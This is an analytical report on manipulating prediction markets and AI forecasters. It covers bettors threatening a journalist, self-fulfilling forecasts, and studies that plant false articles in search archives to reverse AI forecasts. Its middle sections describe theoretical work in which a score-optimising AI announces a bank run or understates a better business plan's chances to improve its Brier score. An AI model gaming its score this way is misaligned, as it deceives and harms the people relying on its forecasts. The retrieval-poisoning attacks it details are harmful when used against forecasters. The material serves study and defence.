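Bettors have also put pressure on journalists. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) recounts that strangers asked him to write that the missile had been intercepted, which would have made "no" the winning answer. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. Another bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings. A man who spoke of losing $900,000 then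 threatened Fabian's life and described his family.

Fabian went to the police and did not change the report, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. But the threats had frightened him enough that he considered changing the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A reporter who gave in might never tell anyone, so public cases probably understate how often such pressure works.

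Some bettors don't need to pressure anyone because they control the event themselves. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange ended an earnings call by reading out all the words that people had bet he would say. US prosecutors have charged two baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that gamblers could win bets on them. Macey and Enriques, who describe both cases, want exchanges to refuse contracts that a participant can easily influence. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which the law forbids because it gives the buyer a reason to want the stranger dead. Their rule would bar bets on a referee's next call but allow bets on a national election.

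If nobody is betting on the event anywhere, the motive in all these cases disappears because there is no payout. But if there is a market, an AI forecaster may read the same altered map or forged email as everyone else. Someone who tampered with the evidence to win a bet would then accidentally manipulate the AI forecast too.

### Disputes over wording

The contract on Iran also shows how people who don't read the rules can misinterpret a price. Its title was "Iran strikes Israel on…?", but intercepted missiles did not count, even if they landed in Israel and caused damage. The price was therefore not the probability of an Iranian attack in the ordinary sense, and traders who had studied the rules could profit from those who had not.

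An AI forecaster gains nothing by exploiting a loophole, and a user can explain what the question means. Alexander thinks this matters most for decisions. Suppose the Democrats want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have a better chance of winning the presidency. A forecaster might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance if nominated and Newsom 50%, because the party would nominate her only in an economic crisis, when voters would be angry with the Republicans. Newsom might still do better than her in that crisis. No contract can settle which candidate would do better in the same circumstances, because the party will nominate only one. But a user can ask an AI forecaster that question, and FutureSearch added a feature for it after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay.

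The drawback is that nobody can check the answer, so any error a manipulator introduces will never appear in the system's track record.

Whoever asks an AI system for a forecast also chooses the wording of the question, which can change the answer. One early user of FiveThirtyNine got answers between 10% and 78% to basically the same question about AI. Current systems are much better forecasters, but someone who wants a particular number can still try many wordings and publish the most convenient answer.

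### What a second run can tell you

An AI forecast costs $8 and takes five minutes, so anyone can check it by running the forecaster again. If separate runs on the same question differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of nine runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, because independent errors partly cancel out.

Averaging does not cancel errors that the runs share. If a false article reaches 80% of runs and shifts each of those by 10 points, the average will shift by about 8 points, however many runs there are. The runs that missed the article may disagree with the rest, which would warn the user. But if every run finds it, they will all agree, and the user may become more confident in a wrong answer.

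Cheap reruns also help anyone who wants to mislead the public. With the same standard deviation of 6 points, the highest of 20 runs will be about 11 points above the average. A campaign could pay $160 for 20 forecasts and publish only the highest, without tampering with the system. Readers could protect themselves by running the question again, if they knew the exact wording and had access to the same system.

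It is harder to give different people different forecasts with a market, because everyone sees the same price. Alexander expects markets to remain useful for this reason even when AI forecasters are more accurate. If two people's AI systems disagree about a president, or a government has biased one of them, both can still look at the market.

### People who want influence

Some manipulators want publicity or influence rather than money, perhaps including the trader who attacked Bush's price in 2004. They would have as much reason to target an AI forecast as a prediction market if voters or officials took the forecast seriously.

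The incentive will grow as more people use AI forecasts to make decisions. Alexander expects investors to ask AI forecasters how much a new product will earn, and defence analysts to cite them on whether a fighter jet is likely to be useful. A company that hopes to sell the jet would gain far more from a favourable forecast than most traders could make on Polymarket, and it would not need to place a bet.

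Payouts can also return indirectly, such as when an AI forecaster's owner bets according to its forecasts. An exchange could also list a contract on the number a well-known AI forecaster will publish, as Polymarket let people bet on its own election price in 2024. The forecaster's operator could do little to stop the exchange.

### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect the event it is about. Research on elections suggests that polls can create bandwagon effects, and *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) argues that similar effects from market prices are hard to rule out. If prices do have such effects, manipulating a forecast could help make it come true.

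Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the true probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

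This formula has three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes one of these, the chance of a run will equal the forecast. Any other forecast is slightly wrong, and the newspaper has to update it. A forecast of 55% makes the true chance 53.8%, and repeated updates lower the forecast to 10%. A forecast of 65% makes the true chance 66%, and repeated updates raise the forecast to 90%.

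A manipulator who pushes the forecast from 55% to 65% just once can therefore turn an unlikely bank run into a likely one. Afterwards the forecast of 90% is accurate, so its Brier score doesn't reveal the manipulation. The same thing could happen in a market. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets lead to forecasts that are self-consistent, or nearly so, but these aren't necessarily the best of the self-consistent forecasts. Once depositors have reacted and a run really is 90% likely, traders can't expect to profit by selling at 90 cents, so the usual defence against manipulation no longer works.

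An AI forecaster could also cause a run without any outside manipulator. If the newspaper's AI honestly forecasts 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.09. If it announces that a run is certain, the true chance rises to 94.6% and its expected score improves to 0.054. An AI that optimized only for its score would announce the run. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that the usual scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions.

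A false forecast can be even harder to notice when someone uses the forecasts to choose between two options. Suppose a company is choosing between a business plan with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the company picks the better plan, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the AI claims that the better plan has only a 20% chance, the company picks the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The company never tries the better plan, so it never discovers the lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses a version of this example, which comes from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

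An AI forecaster may therefore still have something to gain from influencing the events it predicts. Training a system only on past events removes the most direct way for it to learn to do this, because it can't have influenced those events. Hudson argues that the behaviour could still arise, for example if a model picks whichever prediction it expects to score best, or if companies keep the systems with the best scores. The evidence so far comes from theory and simple simulations rather than from AI forecasters in use.

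Hudson's remedy is to have two or more AI forecasters compete and to score each one relative to the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps its competitors just as much. In a small experiment, this kind of training also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. Relative scoring would not stop an outsider from misleading all the forecasters at once.

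### Which routes close

| Route | Does it close when nobody trades on the forecast? |
|---|---|
| Moving the forecast by trading | Fully, unless the system reads market prices |
| Exploiting the wording of a contract | Fully for the other side of a bet, which no longer exists; whoever asks the question can still choose misleading words |
| Tampering with the event or its record for money | Partly: the motive remains if people bet on the event elsewhere |
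| Publishing only the most convenient forecast | No, and cheap reruns make it easier |
| Misleading the forecaster to sway a decision | No |
| Changing the event through the forecast | No |

An AI forecaster's advantage is therefore greatest on questions nobody bets on, such as whether a company's new factory will open on time. It is smallest on elections and wars, where bettors already have reasons to distort the evidence and campaigns or governments may want to influence the forecast.

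## What a false news article does to an AI forecast

Someone who wants to sway a decision can try to mislead an AI forecaster with a false news article. In experiments from late 2026, frontier models that read a single false article reversed about three-quarters or more of the forecasts that had contradicted it. But the article has no effect unless the system finds it when searching. Some simple systems found it in only 2% of runs, while the most thorough ones found it in about 90%.

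### Testing without publishing anything false

The most realistic experiment would be to post a fake news story online and see whether it changes AI forecasts, but the story could also mislead people. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, considered it unethical to pollute public information. To test AI agents that search the web and write reports, they instead altered the search results before the agents received them, so the false text never appeared on the web.

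Live searches also make it hard to score forecasts fairly. Researchers usually test forecasters on questions that have already been resolved, and the web now contains the answers. Search engines can restrict results by date, but later information still gets through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, asked Google for pages from before each of 393 questions had opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. For example, a 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, the event the question asked about. An AI forecaster had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.11 when it read the most revealing pages, compared with 0.24 when it read only pages without leaked information.

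A frozen archive solves both problems. It is a fixed collection of articles from before the forecast date, and only the researchers' own systems search it. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, built an archive of 7.36 million news articles after finding similar faults in the date filters of commercial search services.

Researchers then run the forecaster on the same question several times:

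- In the clean run, it works from the archive alone.
- In the attacked run, the researchers add a false article and change nothing else.
- In the control run, they add a genuine article instead. Any new and relevant article can move a forecast, so this run helps to show how much of the effect comes from the false claim.
- In a second clean run, they add nothing. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so some forecasts switch sides by chance. The share that do so is the noise floor.

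In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) describe an AI system forecasting the change in Disney's share price over the five days after June 26, 2026. Without the false article, seven of the system's eight internal forecasts were positive, and the average was a rise of 1.4%. The researchers then added an article about an invented $2.5 billion fine, and the system found the article through its own search. This time, seven of the eight forecasts were negative, and the average was a fall of 2.4%.

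Researchers measure how well such an attack works by its exposure and reversal rates. Exposure is the share of runs in which the article reaches the model. Reversal is the share of forecasts opposed to the article that switch to its side. To measure exposure, researchers add the article to the archive and let the system search as usual. They measure reversal separately by giving the article directly to the model.

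A forecast on a yes-or-no question reverses when it crosses 50%, which makes reversal a rough measure of a false article's effect. A move from 49% to 51% counts as a reversal even though it would hardly affect anyone's decision, while a move from 10% to 45% doesn't, though it could matter a great deal to an insurer.

### Small models followed the article

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested AI forecasters on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, two-thirds of which came from Polymarket. The forecasters ran on small models that anyone can download. They searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles but could use only those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. For each question, the model wrote search queries, rated the results for relevance, summarised the best ones and made five forecasts, and the system reported the median.

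In the main test, the false articles supported a yes answer, so only forecasts that started below 50% could flip. One article flipped 56% of them to yes, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Random variation alone flipped 12%.

Any relevant news would cause part of this effect. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles, 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% switched to yes. Five false articles switched 74%, so the false claims account for about 44 percentage points of that. They report no such control for a single article, so the 56% probably also includes some switches that any relevant article would have caused.

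The forecasters were also weak to begin with. The main one had a Brier score of 0.250 in its clean runs, the same as a forecaster who always answers 50%. Market prices on the same questions scored 0.074. A second version was more accurate but slightly easier to mislead. Lu and Zhang told it to rely more on base rates and to treat single-source reports sceptically, and they let it keep only the most relevant articles. Its clean score improved to 0.184, but five false articles moved 77% of its eligible forecasts to yes.

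This is probably because the false articles were about exactly the question the forecaster was trying to answer. The model rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles, so stricter selection removed mostly genuine articles. On average, the original forecaster kept ten articles, 4.1 of them false, while the stricter one kept five, 3.7 of them false.

The publisher's name made almost no difference to the forecast. Lu and Zhang labelled the same five articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure websites or from the outlets most common in the archive. The average forecast rose by 21.5 percentage points with the major agencies, 21.2 with the obscure websites and 21.4 with the most common outlets. A human reader would usually trust a report from a major agency more than the same report on an unknown website.

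Some forecasts moved much further than the average. One question asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, which it did not. The market probability was 9% and the clean forecast was 15%. After the model read five false articles about Tether's finances, its forecast was 95%.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a small model trained specifically to forecast. They put one misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model followed the article on about 84% of the questions and considered but rejected it on about 15%.

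When the false article swayed the model's forecast, the written reasoning usually mentioned it. The forecast followed the article without any mention of it on only 2.5% of the questions. Someone who reads the reasoning behind a suspicious forecast therefore has a good chance of seeing which article swayed it. But the reasoning doesn't always show everything that influenced the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed genuine articles that had clearly affected the probability, the written reasoning stayed essentially the same in 23% of cases.

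### Larger models did too

Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that larger commercial models are not more sceptical, although Lu and Zhang thought they might be. Zhang and Stadie tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on 183 questions about share prices. They also tested all of these except Claude on 308 resolved questions from forecasting platforms, mostly prediction markets. The models had no built-in information about the period, so their forecasts depended on the news they were given.

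In the first test, the researchers gave the model five passages, including the false article. The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the market questions, compared with noise floors of 17% and 5%. The floor was higher for stocks because many clean forecasts were close to zero, so a small random change could turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

No model resisted false articles well. The articles reversed 73% to 77% of forecasts on the market questions, depending on the model. On the stock questions, they reversed from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. The subject made more difference than the model. The articles reversed 88% of forecasts on politics, 83% on economic releases and 51% on sports. Sports forecasts may be harder to move because a team's past results are good evidence about its next match, whatever the latest news is.

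A genuine article in the same position changed the forecaster's decision (up, down or too small to act on) about a third as often as the false article did. On stock forecasts, the genuine article changed the decision 22% of the time and the false one 64%. On the market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%.

The researchers chose the false articles to support one answer to the question, while the genuine ones were simply recent and relevant. This comparison therefore does not show that false news sways models' forecasts more than true news does. A true report that Disney faced a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have moved the forecast just as far, and it should have, so the models' error was treating the reported event as real.

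The models had little ability to tell false articles from genuine ones. Zhang and Stadie showed four of them one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. At these rates, a model that reads one false passage and four genuine ones would flag about 2.8 on average, including 1.8 genuine ones. Removing every flagged passage as a defence would therefore discard almost half of the genuine news.

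The models did better when the researchers told them that exactly one of the five passages was false; they then identified it 94% of the time. A forecaster in ordinary use gets no such hint. Without one, the models questioned whether the invented event was real in only 4–6% of the explanations that Zhang and Stadie examined.

Zhang and Stadie also gave models two false articles that contradicted each other. A careful analyst would probably become less certain, but the models still picked a side. Without the false articles, one model forecast a rise of 0.6% for Texas Instruments. It then read about an invented large contract and an invented government lawsuit. It predicted a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first, though the order usually mattered less than in this example. Of the 614 explanations across all tests of this kind, 83% mentioned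 the conflict, but none expressed uncertainty about the direction.

Forecasts that looked further ahead were harder to reverse. On a separate set of stock questions from ForecastBench, the reversal rate was 72% for forecasts seven days ahead and 54% for forecasts 30 days ahead. Lu and Zhang also found the weakest effect on Metaculus questions, which tend to look further ahead. This may be because a single event has less influence on what happens over a longer period.

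The 30-day figure does not measure how long a false article keeps affecting an AI forecast. Rasooly and Rozzi followed their distorted market prices for 60 days, but neither of these studies tracked an AI forecaster over time.

### Thorough searches find more false articles

The effect in practice depends on both exposure and reversal. Zhang and Stadie tested five systems that make one forecast from a few passages. Four found the false article in 2–4% of runs. The fifth, which combined keyword search with search by meaning and then re-ranked the results, found it in 15%.

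When this fifth system found the article, it reversed 76% of opposing forecasts. When it did not, 20% reversed anyway because of random variation. The overall rate should therefore be

0.15 × 76% + 0.85 × 20% = 11.4% + 17% = 28.4%.

Noise alone would have produced a rate of 20% without a planted article, so the article added only about 8 points to reach 28%. Reporting the 28% alone would make the attack look more than three times as effective as it was.

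The best AI forecasters search far more than this. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two of them from published descriptions. The first, Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster, uses ten agents that search independently. The second, xAI's entry on ForecastBench, averages eight runs of Grok. The table shows the results when each system did its own searching.

| Questions | Single search: exposure | Single search: reversal | AIA Forecaster: exposure | AIA Forecaster: reversal | Grok system: exposure | Grok system: reversal |
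|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

Exposure was much higher in the larger systems partly because a run counted as exposed if even one agent or internal run found the article. If ten agents searched independently and each had a 19% chance of finding it, at least one would find it 88% of the time. Thorough searching makes these systems more accurate because one agent can find what another missed, but it also makes them more likely to find a false article.

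On the stock questions, the single search and the AIA Forecaster both had an overall reversal rate of 33%. But the single search rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were noise. The AIA Forecaster usually found it, and it combines several forecasts, which reduces random variation. In a related test, a system that took the median of eight forecasts had a noise floor of only 9%, so most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals were due to the article. On the politics questions, both larger systems reversed at least twice as often as the single search.

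Genuine news can keep an AI forecaster from finding a false article. On questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, searches found the article in only 5% of runs because so many real price reports ranked above it. When a model did read the article, 88% of the forecasts that had contradicted it reversed. Questions with little news coverage may therefore be easier to manipulate, just as thinly traded markets are.

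Once a large system finds a false article, the other material it reads dilutes the article's influence. When Zhang and Stadie made sure that every agent read the article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of the stock forecasts that had opposed it, compared with 80% for single-search systems running the same models. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading about 22 passages instead of five, which made the false one a much smaller share of the material. Averaging the agents' forecasts helped only slightly because they had all read the same article. With Grok 4.20 as the model, the extra passages hardly helped, and the system reversed 96% of opposing forecasts.

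The AIA Forecaster's supervisor model investigates disagreements between agents, so it might have caught the problem. In 29% of attacked runs, it noted that only one report supported the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article.

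### Average accuracy can hide the harm

In Zhang and Stadie's stock test, a forecaster that relied on false news did not soon get a bad track record. The table shows how often the single-search systems predicted the right direction.

| Did the share price move the way the article implied? | Questions | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 87 | 50% | 15% |
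| Yes | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The overall accuracy with the article is the weighted average of the two groups:

(87 × 15% + 96 × 86%) / 183 = 52%.

The researchers had chosen each article's direction before anyone knew what the share price would do, so the articles were right about half the time. Because the forecaster followed the articles, it was also right about half the time. An owner who looked only at average accuracy would see a slight improvement that could be due to chance, even though the articles now determined most of the forecasts.

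Lu and Zhang found that false articles can also make the average score much worse, or even improve it. Only 15% of their questions resolved yes. Five false articles supporting yes worsened the main forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451, which any owner would notice. Five supporting no improved it to 0.217, because the forecaster had been giving probabilities that were too high. So the change in the average score depends partly on whether the false articles support the more common outcome.

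If a manipulator targets only one question, the average will barely change, so an operator would have to look at the sources behind that forecast.

### How far the results apply to live systems

The laboratory figures for reversal are more reliable than those for exposure. Reversal depends mainly on how a model responds to the text it is given, and all three groups of researchers found that models usually follow a false article. Exposure depends on the archive and the search software, which may be quite different in a commercial product.

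Zhang and Stadie's archives held only 2,867 to 4,521 passages each, and a false article on the open web would compete with far more text. But a large archive may not be enough to protect a forecaster, because Lu and Zhang's search system found 84% of the false articles they added to an archive of 17.4 million. In both studies, the researchers put the articles straight into the archive, whereas a real manipulator would first need a search engine to index the article and rank it highly.

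The two large systems were reconstructions that searched these archives instead of the web. Stadie also co-wrote the technical report on the AIA Forecaster, which should have helped in rebuilding that system. But the companies that run the originals may have changed them or added undisclosed protections. The results therefore show a weakness in the design, but they don't measure how often either company's product fails.

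Zhang and colleagues' experiments with research agents, though not about forecasting, give some idea of how often an agent using a real search engine would see planted text. In one test, the researchers asked 460 questions about dietary supplements and added a mention of an invented compound to their own copy of one of the search results. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs. When it did, the agent's report mentioned the compound 46.5% of the time, so about 10% of all reports did. The 21.5% exposure rate is closer to the rate for Zhang and Stadie's single search than to the rates for their large systems.

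### Planted pages that AI products repeated

False pages on the live web have already misled AI products. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technology journalist who posted a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among tech reporters that put the journalist first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating it, though Claude was not fooled. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a company can't train and release a new model in a day.

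In a Swedish experiment in early 2024, a team led by Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two research papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The papers contained obvious jokes, including references to Star Trek and The Simpsons. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity still presented the disease as real. ChatGPT first described it as probably made up, then a few days later described it as real.

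In both cases, the subject was invented, so probably little or no genuine information contradicted the false pages. Forecasting questions about new or obscure events can have a similar problem.

Propagandists have also gotten chatbots to repeat invented political news. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about a false claim that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder, which traces the story to a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. An AI forecaster that believed the story could easily have overestimated the damage to the speaker's party in an election.

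Broader tests have had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found in January that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although some of the AI summaries in search engines were less reliable. The two tests used different questions and products, so they don't show whether chatbots improved between January and August.

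Both tests also used claims that someone had already identified as false, so the chatbots may have been able to find corrections online. A false report published the day before an election leaves much less time for anyone to correct it.

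## Whether an AI forecast is independent of market prices

Many AI forecasting systems receive market prices in their prompts or find them when they search, so someone who distorts a market price may also distort an AI forecast, even without publishing false news. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the system relies on the price.

### How a price gets into a forecast

Sometimes researchers put the price in the prompt. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold, and models on its tournament leaderboard receive the platform's own probability with each of those questions. That number is typically about 10 days old, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

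A model that can search may also find market prices. Bastani and colleagues think more capable models could look up relevant markets without being told to. To prevent this, Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in some of their tests, but a model could still find odds quoted in news articles.

Developers can bring in prices at other stages too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis on training models to forecast, treats market prices as its best substitute for true probabilities when it does not use actual outcomes. Other developers average the model's finished forecast with the market price.

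### How closely AI forecasts follow prices

In 2025 GPT-4.5 was the most accurate language model on ForecastBench's market questions, even though several newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

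ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. It reports accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after adjusting for difficulty, so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50 and higher is better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives these results for market questions:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
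| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.93 |

The price therefore accounted for nearly all of the baseline models' apparent skill, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. But these models use simple prompts and have no access to news, so without the price they have little information about recent events. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a system with good search would depend on the price.

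Some of the more elaborate systems also stay close to the market price. Dominus found that one of the top 30 entries forecast within half a point of the price 67% of the time, and another did so 58% of the time.

This resemblance doesn't prove that the systems copied market prices. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer. Forecasters who read the same news should also reach similar conclusions. Alur and colleagues found evidence of this on 1,750 open markets when they hid the prices from their AIA Forecaster. They calculated a Brier score with the market price in place of the outcome, so a lower score meant closer agreement with the market. The score was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it, so reading the news brought the forecasts closer to prices that the system couldn't see.

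The human experts saw market prices too. Dominus notes that all 90 market questions in the human version of ForecastBench included the price, and a superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Even so, the superforecasters seem to have improved on the market. On the 57 questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of forecasters Dominus tested, which was 527. Only the superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI came close to showing that they could improve on the price.

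*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concludes that larger models added no more information than smaller ones. It finds that superforecasters did add information, though it had only one round of human forecasts to examine.

The Financial Times ran a different test, on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, the newspaper found an AI forecaster about as accurate as the market. The AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its forecast of the April 2026 meeting. In its explanation for the September 2025 meeting, it named Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities of a rate change.

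But its forecasts did not always match those numbers. Before the September meeting, the AI's probability of a rate cut dipped below 90% while the market's stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters stayed at 100%, and the Fed cut rates. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters also beat the market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024.

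A forecaster takes little risk by relying on interest-rate futures, because they are so heavily traded that distorting their prices would be very expensive. Relying on market prices is riskier in a congressional race where a few thousand dollars might move the price.

Alur and colleagues provide the best evidence that an AI forecaster can add information of its own. They tested forecasts with and without search, and with and without prices, on the 76 ForecastBench questions from forecasting platforms. The table shows the Brier scores.

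| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so the system with search did better than the market even without the price. The comparison used only 76 questions, so this advantage may not be reliable.

The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price on the 1,610 questions from a liquid market. But a weighted average of the two, with 67% of the weight on the price, improved the score from the price's 0.111 to 0.106. Adding the AI forecasts should not have helped if they were only inaccurate copies of the price.

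### How a false price passes through

A simple model shows why the degree of reliance matters. Suppose an AI forecaster calculates

forecast = *w* × price + (1 − *w*) × own estimate,

where *w* is the weight on the market price. A forecaster with *w* = 0 ignores the price, and one with *w* = 1 copies it. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose the price and the AI's own estimate are both 50%, and a manipulator then buys yes shares until the price reaches 55%. If *w* = 0.8, the new forecast is

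0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54%.

The false 5-point move in the price has shifted the AI forecast by 4 points.

Now suppose traders look at the AI forecast and trade until the price has moved halfway to it. If *w* = 0, the forecast is still 50%, so they bring the price down from 55% to 52.5%. If *w* = 0.8, the forecast is 54%, so they bring the price down only to 54.5%.

If the AI then reads the new price and the traders respond again, each round multiplies the remaining error by (1 + *w*)/2. The next table shows how slow the correction becomes.

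| Weight on the price (*w*) | Initial error in the AI forecast | Error in the price after one round | Rounds until the price error is below 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2.5 points | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Never |

Outside estimates seemed to help Manifold's markets recover in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, but an AI forecast can help in this way only to the extent that it is independent of the market price. A forecast that follows the price may even do harm, because someone who sees 55% on the market and 54% from an AI might take the agreement as confirmation when both numbers reflect the same manipulative trade.

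Some designs set the weight openly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, studied 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would use a particular word in an earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 news and the company's previous call, and tried several ways of using the price:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.199 |
| Price included as one more piece of information | 0.167 |
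| Instruction to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 |

The blend was the most accurate, though only by 0.001. It gave the market price a 70% weight, chosen because it worked best on a separate set of questions. If the price was 45% and the model's updated forecast was 80%, the blend gave 55.5%.

The price's total influence on the blend is greater than 70% because the model's updated forecast also starts from the price. If that forecast moves half a point for every point the price moves, a false 5-point price move would shift the blend by 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.25 points. Kim and colleagues did not measure this effect or study what happens when such forecasts feed back into the market.

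Giving the market price most of the weight in an AI forecast makes sense if the aim is the best average score and prices are usually not manipulated. It also lets anyone who can move the price of a small contract move the AI forecast by most of that amount.

The longer a false price lasts, the more likely it is to affect an AI forecast. The nine-second jump that Kalshi reported in the Los Angeles mayoral market would affect only an AI forecaster that checked the price during those nine seconds. In the Manifold experiment, more than half of the distortion remained after two months, so it could have affected almost any forecast made in that time. A system that uses a stored price from 10 days ago can also repeat an error that traders corrected more than a week ago.

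### When AI forecasters trade

AI forecasters can also introduce errors into market prices. If an AI system trades on its own forecasts, a planted article that misleads it can move the price.

Suppose an AI trader reads a false article and raises its estimate from 50% to 70%. In the small Manifold market from the earlier example, it could keep buying until the price reached 70%, at an expected loss of about 9 units if the true chance was still 50%. A more cautious trader would stop buying sooner, but in either case its owner would bear the loss and the manipulator would pay only for the article.

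A second AI forecaster might then read both the article and the new price. If it treats them as independent evidence, it will become too confident, because the article caused the price to rise.

Traders who know that the article is false can profit by reversing the move. This defence is weaker if many of them use similar models that make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which ten AI agents traded with $100 each. Each agent could see the current price and bet when its confidence was higher. The agents were all right or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would have been. Ten independent agents that are each right 44% of the time would all be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

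Shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Under a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

The simulation mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, and its agents followed a simple betting rule. It included no false news. The simulation shows that AI traders can be wrong together, but it doesn't measure how often a planted article would move a real market.

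AI systems are already trading. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that they can bet on hundreds of markets every week. The founder who made $2 million on Kalshi told him that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the same profits. That competition could correct prices faster when the systems are right, but it could push prices further from the truth if they all rely on the same false article.

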